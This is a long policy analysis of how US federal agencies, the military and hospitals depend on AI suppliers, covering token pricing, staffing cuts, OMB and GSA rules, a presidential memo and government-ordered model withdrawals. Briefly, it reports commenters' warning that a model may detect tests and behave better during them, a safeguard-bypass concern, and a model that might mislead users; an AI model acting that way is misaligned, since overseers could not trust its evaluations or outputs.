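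USAi, the GSA website that lets staff switch between several companies' models, stopped being free around the start of September (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*). GSA has not published the fee. Its AI architecture lead, Ryan Palmer, argued in October that USAi was still worth having because it spares agencies months of security approval and testing (Bracken, 2026, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*). But agencies short of money may now be tempted to drop USAi, even though it would make their next change of supplier easier.

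A percentage discount also leaves agencies exposed to changes in the list price. OpenAI launched its flagship model GPT-6 Astra in September at twice the price of its predecessor, according to the AI company Yotta Labs (2026). At half price, agencies paid as much per token for Astra as ordinary customers had paid for the older model. OpenAI's agreement includes "most-favored pricing protections", according to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026). Under such clauses, the seller normally promises that no comparable customer will get a better price, but OpenAI could still raise the price for everyone. Later in September, OpenAI also halved the prices of its cheaper models.

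### How paying by the token changes a budget

An agency that pays a flat fee knows the year's bill in advance. Under consumption pricing, the bill depends on how much text its staff send to the model and how much the model generates, including the reasoning it does before answering.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a price of $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output, so an agency with the 50% discount would pay $5 and $25. If a typical question uses 2,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, it costs 3.5 cents at the discounted price. The consulting firm McKinsey estimates that agents, which work through a task in many steps, use five to 30 times as many tokens per task as a chatbot question, according to Blake (2026), in *Federal AI Contracts Face Higher Costs as Subsidies End*. This example assumes that agents use 20 times as many and that a year has 220 working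 days.

| Invented employee | Daily use | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light user | 10 questions | $0.35 | $77 |
| Heavy user | 20 agent tasks | $14.00 | $3,080 |

An office with 950 light users and 50 heavy ones would pay about $227,000 a year, and the heavy users would account for two thirds of it. If another 50 people took up agents, the bill would rise to about $377,000 without the office hiring anyone or buying a new product. Tracy Woo of Forrester, quoted by Wilkinson, warned that a few "power users" turn successful adoption into a budgeting challenge.

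The waived fee saves the agency $180 a year for each light user, while the token discount saves $77.

These costs are small compared with the value of the time that AI seems to save. The 19 minutes a day that Copilot seemed to save British officials are worth far more than 35 cents. A programmer who costs $60 an hour would have to save 14 minutes a day to justify spending $14 a day. So price alone would rarely be a good reason for an office to give up AI, and an office that needed to save money could use a cheaper model. GPT-6 Sol costs a fifth as much as Astra, so switching to it would cut the $227,000 bill to about $45,000.

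The bigger difficulty is that the money can run out partway through the year. US agencies are not allowed to spend more than Congress has given them, so a manager who underestimates usage must find savings elsewhere or limit use of the tool. GSA tells agencies to set limits on usage and check it regularly, and OpenAI has promised them usage estimates and spending controls.

Consumption pricing makes it cheaper to keep a spare supplier. An agency that mainly uses ChatGPT can also hold an approved Claude account and pay nothing while the account is idle.

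Prices may also encourage agencies to switch suppliers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the same list price as Astra, according to CloudZero, which sells software for tracking computing costs. After the two discounts, Claude would cost 20% more per token, though one model may need fewer tokens than the other for the same job.

### The Army runs out of tokens

The US Army is the clearest known case of a government body cutting its AI use because of consumption limits. It used Ask Sage, the commercial service that offers several companies' models. In May 2026 the Army's chief information officer announced that users would have unlimited tokens. By mid-June they had used up the shared supply and the Army had brought back limits, according to an email to staff at its Combat Capabilities Development Command. Wired reported the email, and Slashdot's *The Army Is Burning Through Its AI Tokens*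 (2026) quotes it. The Army had not decided whether to renew the supply after October 1.

The reported supply is so small that it is hard to believe. TechRadar's *US Army forced to reinstate limits on AI token usage* (2026) reports that an annual package contained 100 million tokens and that each employee could use about 200,000 a month. At that rate, one package would last about 42 people a year, so presumably either the Army bought many packages or the figure is wrong. At the discounted Astra prices, 100 million tokens would cost between $500 and $2,500. Ask Sage sets its own prices, but the shortage looks more like poor planning than a sign that the Army could not afford AI.

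John Mark Suhy, technology chief of the contractor Greystones Group, objected that the limits applied equally to everyone. In *AI tokens are a consumable. The Pentagon should manage them like one*, Suhy (2026) contrasts someone tidying up slides with someone whose analysis affects which equipment the Army sends to its troops. The Army had no way to protect the second person's work. Suhy also accepts that staff adjusted and the work went on. This is one contractor's opinion, but it suggests that these engineers could manage with less AI in peacetime.

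They might not have managed so easily in a war. The Defense Department reportedly used about 20 billion tokens a day during the 38-day operation against Iran. If a command had reached its limit then, its analysts would have been in much the same position as if the supplier had withdrawn the model. Suhy wants the military to keep a reserve of tokens that can't be used for routine work, as it does with fuel and ammunition.

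### "Behavioral dependency"

In August, FedScoop reported a worry that federal workers had come to depend on their AI tools out of habit, even where nothing technical stopped them from switching. The argument comes from Jessica Tillipman, the procurement law specialist who later criticised HHS's sole-source contract for Claude. In a paper published in March, she argued that the nominal prices made the deals look low-risk, but that the real costs would come later, when agencies had to unwind months of reliance after losing their bargaining power.

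Tillipman argues from how such pricing usually works. Federal purchasing rules already warn agencies about suppliers that bid below cost to win a customer and recover the money later. ProPublica describes a precedent, the "free" security upgrade that Microsoft gave government customers during the Biden administration. But security software is harder to replace than a chatbot, which staff can do without for a day, because an agency can't safely leave a gap in its security while it changes products.

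Tillipman also told a webinar that she would "weep" if she were made to delete a Claude account with its saved projects. Her example and the purchasing rules don't show how much work an agency would lose. HHS and the State Department dropped Claude quickly in March, which suggests the loss may be small.

GSA did not answer FedScoop's questions about renewals, but Laura Stanton, the acting head of its purchasing arm, defended OneGov at the same webinar, arguing that the government loses leverage when agencies buy separately. Her argument does not fully address Tillipman's objection, because a very large customer can win a good discount and still be unable to credibly threaten to leave.

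The renewals gave each side some support. OpenAI and Anthropic moved agencies from nominal prices to real ones, and no agency is known to have left, as Tillipman would have expected. But both companies offered large discounts and required no minimum purchase, and Google twice kept its price at 47 cents. If the suppliers had been sure that their customers were trapped, they would have had little reason to be so generous, unless they were still trying to win more customers.

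Switching off an AI system would affect the public much more if an agency depended on it than if staff used it out of habit. Gray Barrett, a State Department official, estimates that StateChat saves its users about two hours a week, or 5% of a 40-hour week, which is in line with the British trials. Without it, diplomats would complain and take longer to write cables, but embassies would stay open. If an agency used AI to answer its phones and no longer employed enough operators to take over, callers would get no answer. That agency would find AI far harder to switch off than the State Department would, even if fewer of its staff were enthusiastic about it.

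However, habit can make a switch-off less effective. In a Thomson Reuters study cited by FedScoop, 27% of government professionals said they had used AI tools their organisation had not approved. If an agency withdrew a popular chatbot for safety reasons, some staff might use a similar one on their own phones, as some English doctors did with unapproved scribes.

Some agencies are also moving from general chatbots to tools that a service could come to depend on. Joe Croghan of the National Institutes of Health said in October that his staff had used AI for personal productivity a year earlier and now focused on applications built for particular purposes (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

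### Fewer people to take the work back

Agencies were adopting these tools while losing staff. OPM director Scott Kupor said late in 2025 that about 317,000 employees had left the federal government that year and about 68,000 had joined. The net loss was roughly a tenth of the civilian workforce. Many of those who left had accepted an offer of several months' pay to resign.

In August 2025 Nextgov/FCW reported that the federal chief information officer had said the administration hoped AI would make up for some of the lost staff. The administration had cut staff as part of a general drive to shrink the government, and most agencies had not first shown that AI could do the work. In some offices AI may have taken over the missing people's tasks. In others, the remaining staff may be working harder, or the work may have stopped. Switching off AI would reduce what an office could do only where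 AI had taken over those tasks.

*AI reprices public-sector knowledge work*, a 2026 Federal News Network commentary, describes a slower way for the same thing to happen. At first, generative AI just shortens tasks, so that an analyst finishes a week of document review in an afternoon. Over time, the office hires fewer people because it needs fewer. Nobody loses a job to AI, but after several years the office may have too few trained people to do the work without it.

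Agencies often promise to keep a "human in the loop", a person who checks or approves what the AI does. In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, a security lead and IT programme manager at the Agriculture Department, told a conference in Washington that this was "untenable" because the government no longer had the resources. He wanted AI tools to do the work and report back to staff.

Rojas would let AI agents run without a person only with minimal access, on networks that the agency had analysed and was monitoring continuously. He also called for more regulation of AI. He was one IT official speaking at a conference, and his remarks do not show that the department has stopped checking AI's decisions about farm payments or food safety. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection, speaking at the same event, supported keeping humans in the loop.

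Even so, withdrawing AI will become much harder if other managers reach the same conclusion. A lot depends on how many staff remain. Another invented benefits office receives 1,000 applications a day. A caseworker can decide 10 a day alone, or 20 a day by checking AI-drafted decisions. If the office has to give up AI, it needs 120 working days to hire and train enough people to handle all the applications.

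| Caseworkers when AI stops | How they worked with AI | Decisions per day without AI | Backlog after 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Had time to spare for other work | 1,000 | None |
| 50 | Checked every decision | 500 | 60,000 |
| 10 | Checked a small sample | 100 | 108,000 |

With 100 caseworkers, the office can switch off the AI overnight and lose only the time it was saving. With 50, applicants soon wait months. With 10, the service almost stops, and the office must recruit 90 people with hardly anyone to train them, so 120 days is probably too optimistic. In both smaller offices, the backlog would remain after the new staff arrived, because they could only keep up with new applications.

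The office with 10 caseworkers would struggle even to change suppliers, because it would have few people able to judge the new model's decisions.

The staff who check an AI system's work are often the ones who notice when it goes wrong. If the model began to reject valid applications, the 50 caseworkers who read every draft would probably notice within days, while ten people checking a sample could take much longer unless applicants complained first. Cutting the checkers makes a harmful fault more likely to go unnoticed and more expensive to act on once someone finds it.

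Agencies also need contracting staff to change suppliers, and they have lost many of them. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on the Pentagon's AI strategy, says that retirements, buyouts and layoffs have depleted the acquisition workforce. It warns that officials are gaining discretion over AI purchases while losing the capacity to use that discretion well.

No one knows how far any of this has gone. Agencies publish lists of their AI uses, but they do not show how many people used to do each job or how many still could. No agency has published a test of how long it could run a service without its AI. According to Bot Mutiny, the OneGov agreement requires OpenAI to give GSA data on usage and savings, with a review after one year. The data should show which agencies use ChatGPT most. To find out which of them could still work without it, GSA would also need to ask how many trained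 staff they have left.

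## Rules that require, ease or prevent a switch-off, 2025 and 2026

Since April 2025 the Trump administration has told federal civilian agencies to stop using AI that lacks certain safeguards and to write contracts that make it easier to change suppliers. It has also tried to prevent suppliers from withdrawing models that the military depends on. These rules don't apply to most hospitals, and powers to recall medical devices usually don't cover AI scribes.

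### Agencies must stop AI that lacks safeguards

The White House Office of Management and Budget's memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), gave agencies until April 3, 2026 to document seven minimum safeguards for high-impact AI. These are testing before use, a written impact assessment, continued monitoring, staff training, human oversight, a way to appeal decisions, and a way for users and the public to give feedback. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality".

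The requirement applies to the AI function, not the whole computer system around it. A benefits office could turn off a tool that flags suspicious claims and keep its claims database, as long as someone could still look for fraud. The memo does not define "safely". It exempts small, temporary pilots, national security systems and the intelligence agencies.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard if meeting it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must give written reasons, tell OMB within 30 days and renew the waiver every year. The agency must also publish a summary. These terms favour systems that an agency depends on, because it can more easily argue that interrupting them would be unacceptable.

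### What agencies did at the deadline

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes how 28 agencies responded, or failed to. These were the clearest answers:

| Agency | What it did around April 3, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Labor | Said it had paused or stopped any use that fell short |
| Veterans Affairs | Retired four deployed uses or moved them back to an earlier stage, and kept 90 |
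| NASA | Said it had removed uses that fell short, though its one high-impact use still lacked an independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot, though a spokesperson said it had decommissioned nothing |
| Energy | Relabelled two uses, both Microsoft Copilot products, as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled one use and kept another that did not yet meet every requirement |
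| GSA | Said it had not had to stop anything |

The deadline therefore led agencies to stop some AI, but not much. The four uses at Veterans Affairs were about 4% of its deployed high-impact systems. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services neither answered FedScoop nor published updated lists. Homeland Security's high-impact tools include Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to identify people from photographs.

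FedScoop found only one waiver in use, for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the Energy Department did not class as high-impact. Agencies may have had little need for waivers, because relabelling a system removed it from the rule and M-25-21 sets no penalty for missing the deadline. An agency could keep a tool running this way without admitting that it depended on the tool, so the small number of waivers does not show that agencies could easily have done without their AI.

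Agencies also had more than a year to prepare. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that they had been working on similar safeguards since the Biden administration introduced them in March 2024.

It will be hard to trace what agencies stopped using. OMB requires them to list a retired use for one year, after which they can leave it out. Retired uses also include projects abandoned during development, so counting them would overstate how often agencies switched off something staff relied on.

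### Contracts that make it easier to leave

OMB issued M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), on the same day as M-25-21. This companion memo on buying AI tells agencies to include contract terms that keep the cost of changing suppliers from becoming prohibitive. A contract might require the supplier to pass on its knowledge of the system, let the agency move its data and models elsewhere, and give the agency rights to code written for it.

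Where practicable, agencies should also decide in advance which changes, such as rising costs or worse performance, would lead them to stop using a system. Once an agency decides not to renew a contract, it should agree with the supplier on how to transfer the data and when access will end.

The memo's rules cover contracts that agencies advertised from September 30, 2025, and later extensions of older contracts. GSA had announced its first $1 deals in August 2025. The memo also excludes national security systems, so it did not help the Pentagon replace Claude on classified networks.

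M-25-22 also encourages agencies to test products in realistic conditions before buying them and to look for signs of lock-in, where leaving the supplier would cost too much.

The memo's protections mainly help an agency change suppliers. Neither memo requires an agency to keep enough trained staff to do the work if it stops using AI altogether. M-25-21 comes closest, because its impact assessments must cover the potential effects of "using or not using AI". But an agency could accurately report in that assessment that applicants would wait months without the AI, and still have no plan to prevent the delay.

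### What a second supplier protects against

M-25-22 promotes competition but does not require agencies to keep a second supplier ready. President Trump went further for the military and intelligence agencies on June 5, 2026, when he signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which criticises "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". It gave these agencies 120 days, until October 3, to change their purchasing procedures so they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several companies.

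A second supplier protects an agency if one company goes bankrupt, raises its prices, loses its legal right to sell to the government or refuses a contract term, but not if every model has the same flaw or the government orders agencies to stop using all of them.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose each supplier has a 10% chance of becoming unavailable in a given year for reasons of its own. There is also a 2% chance of an event that stops every supplier at once. With *n* suppliers, the chance of losing all of them is:

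**1 − (1 − 0.10ⁿ) × (1 − 0.02)**

| Approved suppliers | Chance of losing all of them in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11.8% |
| 2 | 3.0% |
| 3 | 2.1% |

A second supplier removes about three quarters of the risk, and a third removes little more. More suppliers cannot bring the risk below 2%, because the remaining risk comes from events that affect them all. An agency can prepare for those events only by keeping another way to do the work.

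The example is also optimistic because it assumes that the suppliers' problems are unrelated. Two suppliers may rent computers from the same cloud provider, and a fault there could stop both.

Changing suppliers can also keep the work going without making it safer. In June 2026, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 because the government was worried about a way around the model's safeguards. According to Just Security, Anthropic said the risk was no greater than with other models already on the market. If so, customers who switched to a competitor avoided an interruption but were still using a model with a similar weakness.

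No public rule sets out how the US government would stop all frontier models at once. M-25-21 covers one use of AI at a time, and the president's February order concerned one company. The June order relied on export controls, which normally govern what companies may send abroad. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for deciding when to use it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

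### GSA tries to limit what suppliers can refuse

In March 2026, about a week after the deadline in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, GSA was preparing its own answer to suppliers' restrictions.

GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft clause for federal AI contracts, would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a system for any lawful purpose until the contract ended. Under the clause, the AI also "must not refuse" a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". MeriTalk connected the draft to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had begun over similar language.

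The draft also said that suppliers would not have to retrain their models. This limited the burden on them, but Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause* points out that suppliers build safety mechanisms into a model during training, so they cannot easily remove them for one customer. A model could therefore still refuse a use after its supplier had deleted the contractual ban on it.

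Other parts of the draft would have made it easier for agencies to change systems. Suppliers would have had to let agencies export conversation histories, uploaded files and custom knowledge bases in formats another system could read. Before retiring a major version of a model, suppliers would also have had to make a reasonable effort to offer its successor alongside it for at least 30 days.

GSA published a narrower draft in June. It limited the government's licence to the work described in the contract and to the model's commercially available features, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). This suggests that an agency would get the ordinary commercial product, presumably with many of its usual safeguards. The draft also exempted common commercial products with built-in AI, such as word processors.

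Suppliers and other commenters still raised many objections at a public listening session on July 14, which Alston & Bird (2026) summarise. The draft required contractors to give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a model, and seven days' notice of changes that weakened safeguards or performance. Commenters called both periods commercially impracticable. Read literally, the 30-day rule could also stop a supplier from quickly replacing a dangerous model with a safer one, unless the agency waived the notice.

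Contractors also said they often had no contract with the developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, and so could not pass the clause's obligations on to them. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that later objected to the draft in writing (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). One complaint was that the clause might exclude open-source AI. Excluding it would be odd for a government worried about suppliers withdrawing their models, because an agency that runs its own copy of an open-weight model can keep using it whatever the developer does.

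Some commenters wanted stricter rules. They warned that a model may detect a test and behave better during it than in normal use. An agency that relied on such tests could keep using a model that it should have switched off.

GSA issued the clause around October 1 without waiting for a formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on October 19 with some of the changes industry groups had requested, according to Robles (2026), *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*.

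### A presidential memo against supplier shutdowns

The June presidential memo contains the broadest limit on suppliers. It requires national security agencies to make sure that no company "possesses the capability" to disable, degrade or materially change, without the government's knowledge and approval, an AI system that personnel depend on.

That is a demanding standard. A contract can forbid a supplier from switching off a model, but if the model runs on the supplier's own computers, the supplier can still do it, and the government can only seek a remedy afterwards. A copy on a government network is much better protected. Anthropic had testified that it could not shut down Claude on a contractor's classified system, so that installation may already have met much of the standard.

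Under the memo, agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year for needs such as critical missions, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Claude Mythos and that the memo allowed a waiver for it. If so, the agency's need for the model gave the model some protection even while the administration was trying to remove its supplier.

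Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, told Breaking Defense there was "absolutely no question" that the memo came from the Anthropic dispute. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement law specialist, saw a wider concern about depending on single suppliers and said the policy would work only if agencies wrote it into their contracts one by one.

The memo's two remedies can also conflict. Using several suppliers makes the government less dependent on any one of them, but excluding a leading company leaves fewer to choose from. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks in his essay in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right* how the United States would benefit from losing a leading AI company's talent and technology.

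### Who should be able to withdraw a military model

The government argues that a supplier should not control military operations, because commanders answer to an elected president and a company's managers do not. A supplier may also know too little about a classified operation to judge what would happen if its model stopped. The Star's *Trump signs AI memo addressing issues in Anthropic-Pentagon feud* (2026) links the memo's language about the chain of command to the Pentagon's fear that a company could seek a veto over its work.

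Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the government has to manage its dependence on a technology it "cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". On this view, a ban on supplier shutdowns makes it safer for the military to adopt AI, because commanders can plan on the tool remaining available.

The argument against the rule is that a supplier may need to act fast on a dangerous flaw. It tests its models and hears from many customers, so it may find the flaw before any military user does. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that the rule stops a company from withdrawing a deployed model on its own, even if it has safety concerns.

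A supplier could still warn the government, which could then switch the model off itself, but the published memo does not name an official to receive such a warning or set a deadline for a decision. A classified annex was due within 90 days and may contain a procedure.

Law360 suggests that the appeals court's September ruling against Anthropic could also make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. If a company hesitated to raise a safety problem for the same reason, a dangerous model could stay in use longer. Few companies would want to risk a contract by making an emergency withdrawal, though a single one might not trigger the memo's termination rule, which concerns a repeated "pattern of conduct".

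Suddenly shutting down a model during an air-defence operation could kill people, but so could keeping one that had begun to mislead its users. A rule could require the supplier to warn a named official at once and the official to decide within hours whether to switch the model off. Commanders would move urgent work to another model in the meantime, but no such rule is public.

The memo also protects only American agencies. A week after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to cut off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 around the world. Just Security reports that many allied governments had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, responded that a country relying on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight".

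### Medical-device rules rarely cover AI scribes

Federal hospitals must follow memo M-25-21, which presumes that AI is high-impact if it is the principal basis for diagnosing or treating a patient. The tools that Veterans Affairs documented include software that helps review colonoscopies and breast exams. An AI scribe that drafts a note for a clinician to check would usually fall outside the high-impact category.

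For other American hospitals, the rules depend largely on whether the software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some health software from that category, including many administrative tools and some programs whose advice a clinician can independently check. Suppliers generally don't treat scribes that only transcribe visits and draft notes as devices. A scribe that also suggested a diagnosis from the conversation could count as one, depending on what it did and how well the clinician could check it. Britain's medicines regulator made a similar distinction in July 2026.

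| Product | United States | England |
|---|---|---|
| Scribe that only drafts notes | Usually not a device | Some products are not devices |
| Software that diagnoses or guides treatment | Often a device | Generally a device |
| Who can order a device recall | Food and Drug Administration | Medicines regulator |

The US Food and Drug Administration can order a recall of a medical device that is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death. Manufacturers start most recalls themselves, and a software recall often means installing a correction instead of removing the product. These powers cover products like the mammography software discussed earlier.

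The regulators cannot use those powers to recall a scribe that is not a device. NHS England can still tell its hospitals to stop using a product, as it did with unapproved scribes in June 2025. No equivalent national body manages private American hospitals, so each hospital or the supplier would normally make that decision.

Contracts between hospitals and scribe companies are mostly confidential. US privacy law requires these contracts to cover the return or destruction of patient data, where feasible, when the contract ends. Hospitals must also have plans to protect and recover electronic patient data in an emergency. These rules do not require a supplier to keep a scribe running or to give a minimum notice before withdrawing it.

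A hospital that wants 90 days' notice, or time to run an old AI scribe alongside its replacement, therefore has to negotiate for it. Even a supplier that agrees may depend on another company's language model, in which case it cannot reliably promise more notice than it gets itself.

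## Are institutions better protected from a switch-off than consumers?

Hospitals, unlike ordinary ChatGPT users, can negotiate for notice before losing their AI scribe. Yet ChatGPT users have gotten a withdrawal reversed faster than any institution has. How well users are protected seems to depend heavily on who ordered the switch-off and what they could lose by it.

### ChatGPT users win back GPT-4o

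On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT without notice, including GPT-4o, which had been the default for most users. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) quotes a user who relied on GPT-4o for creative work and role-play and found GPT-5 a poor replacement.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the next day to restore GPT-4o for subscribers, and by August 12 all paying users had it back. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that some customers had been cancelling their subscriptions, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to restore the model. Doing so was also easy, because OpenAI was still running it for companies that use its models in their own software through its programming interface (API).

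The reprieve lasted six months. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and newer models offered more of the warmth that people had missed. Altman had promised "plenty of notice", but users got 15 days. ChatGPT has so many users that 0.1% could still mean hundreds of thousands of people, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

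Customers on OpenAI's Enterprise plan kept some GPT-5 models until February 19, six days longer than most consumers, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes an option for customers to keep selected older models for a limited period while they adapt their work. The February retirements did not affect companies that used the API. The State Department moved StateChat to GPT-4.1 about two weeks after OpenAI removed that model from ChatGPT.

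### The government forces Anthropic to withdraw two models

The June 2026 withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 affected consumers and institutions on the same evening. Fable 5 was the public model. Mythos 5 had stronger hacking abilities, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations.

Amazon and other companies had warned the government that users could bypass the models' safeguards, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Axios' *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that officials tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The Commerce Department then imposed export controls. Its letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, and barred access for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not screen its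 users by nationality, so it cut off everyone. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was using the model at five o'clock and found it offline at eight, according to Breaking Defense's *How the Commerce crackdown on Anthropic could impact the Pentagon* (2026).

Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its faults. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and Anthropic said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same. It argued that no company can make a model perfectly resistant to such tricks, so the same standard would stop every new release. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own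 security, which might take a few weeks. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, withdrawing Fable 5 gave the government little extra protection against that technique.

Most users still had a good substitute when Anthropic disabled Fable 5. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* that the company's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running. Forrester noted that consumer subscribers paid heavily to use Fable 5, so few of them probably used it regularly. No hospital is publicly known to have lost a clinical service, which is unsurprising because the model had been out for only three days.

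Computer security teams lost more. Companies with access to Mythos had been using it to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers did. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that the order shortened the time they had to prepare (*Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026).

More than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the administration to lift the ban within two days. Their letter complained that the ban had "taken the best models away from defenders". Google sells a competing model, so its interest went beyond regaining a tool it used. Anthropic executives flew to Washington, and daily talks followed.

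### Critical infrastructure gets access back first

The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence service, already had unusual protection. Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the agency was using Mythos in April even though the Pentagon had blacklisted its developer, Anthropic. Breaking Defense describes this as an exemption, though no exemption under the Pentagon's written removal order is publicly known. Bullock thought the rest of the government was quietly retreating from the ban because Mythos was so useful. This is the best evidence that need can protect an AI system, because the NSA had access to other companies' models and still kept using the one the Pentagon was trying to remove.

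The Commerce Department's order removed some of that protection. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that some of the agency's analysts lost access to Mythos 5, though the NSA may have kept earlier versions under older agreements. In an account that an Economist editor posted online, an unnamed official said that teams that tested the agency's internal networks had also lost Mythos. The government was therefore withholding the model until its networks were safer, even from some of the people who had been using it to secure them.

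On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, including major companies and government agencies (Washington Examiner, *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, 2026). Anthropic said the permission covered US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. More than 100 companies and institutions were to get access, though it was unclear at the time which companies (Fatimah, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, 2026). The US government counts healthcare as critical infrastructure, so some hospitals may have been on the list.

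Fable 5 returned on July 1. Two days earlier, the Pentagon and the NSA had not yet approved its release, according to the trade publication Capacity (2026). Both agencies use Anthropic's technology, so they had a say as government users in when the public got the model back.

The order of restoration favored critical infrastructure because officials could vet a hundred organisations more easily than the whole public, and because consumers had never had Mythos 5. Businesses that used Fable 5 waited as long as consumers did.

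It is also unclear how much the executives' letter helped. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick attributed the restoration to two weeks of work with Anthropic. The company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on rules for future models, according to the German broadcaster DW. The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks those promises or circumstances change.

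### Doctors defend scribes, while some patients sue

No large American health system is known to have withdrawn its AI scribe from all its clinicians, so medical associations have not had to fight such a withdrawal, but they have defended scribes in court. The American Medical Association (AMA) filed a joint brief with state medical and hospital associations in a Washington State case about whether patients have a right to the audio recordings of their visits. The judge ruled that patients have no such right and compared the recordings to handwritten notes, according to the AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*.

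A ruling for the patients could have made scribes more expensive to run, because hospitals might have had to store recordings that some products now delete, but it would not have banned them. Still, the case shows that doctors and hospitals can organise quickly in response to a threat to how they use these tools. The AMA has also warned that fragmented rules could hinder adoption, while calling for strong privacy and consent safeguards, according to *AMA outlines 4 AI policy priorities* in Becker's Physician Leadership.

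Doctors do not defend all medical AI. Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend a pilot in which AI renews prescriptions. That system makes a decision that normally requires a doctor's licence, whereas AI scribes take over paperwork that most doctors dislike. Physicians' groups would probably fight hardest to keep AI that assists their members and might welcome the removal of AI that competes with them.

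Some patients object to AI scribes recording their visits. A proposed class action accuses Sharp HealthCare in San Diego of recording visits without telling patients and falsely noting that they had consented (de Marco, 2025, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*). In April 2026, patients sued two more Californian health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, under state privacy laws and the federal Wiretap Act (Hughes, *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use*).

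The lawsuits had spread beyond California by November. A class action in Pittsburgh claims that healthcare providers' use of AI violates Pennsylvania's wiretapping law (O’Brien, 2026, *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor’s office*). In Ohio, a lawsuit accuses Dayton Children's Hospital of letting Abridge take recordings offsite to improve its products (Van Alstin, *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*).

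These are allegations, and a hospital could address many of them by asking for consent properly and limiting what the supplier does with recordings. Damages are the bigger threat to scribes, because a large payout could easily exceed the modest extra revenue the scribes bring in.

### Nurses' unions campaign against AI

Nurses have been the most visible opponents of hospital AI, and their complaints are mainly about staffing. Montefiore Medical Center in New York laid off 12 experienced nurses and replaced them with AI-powered software, according to *National Day of Action set for Sept. 4 to protest AI takeover* (2026). The nurses had recently gone on strike and won a contract with protections against automation, and a member of the union's executive committee said the layoffs violated it. In response, activists planned protests at hospitals across the country, where they would also demand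 single-payer health insurance.

If the union's account is right, Montefiore has also made its software harder to switch off, because the hospital would first need to bring back the nurses or train others. A contract that keeps staff in their jobs therefore also helps the hospital stay able to work without the software.

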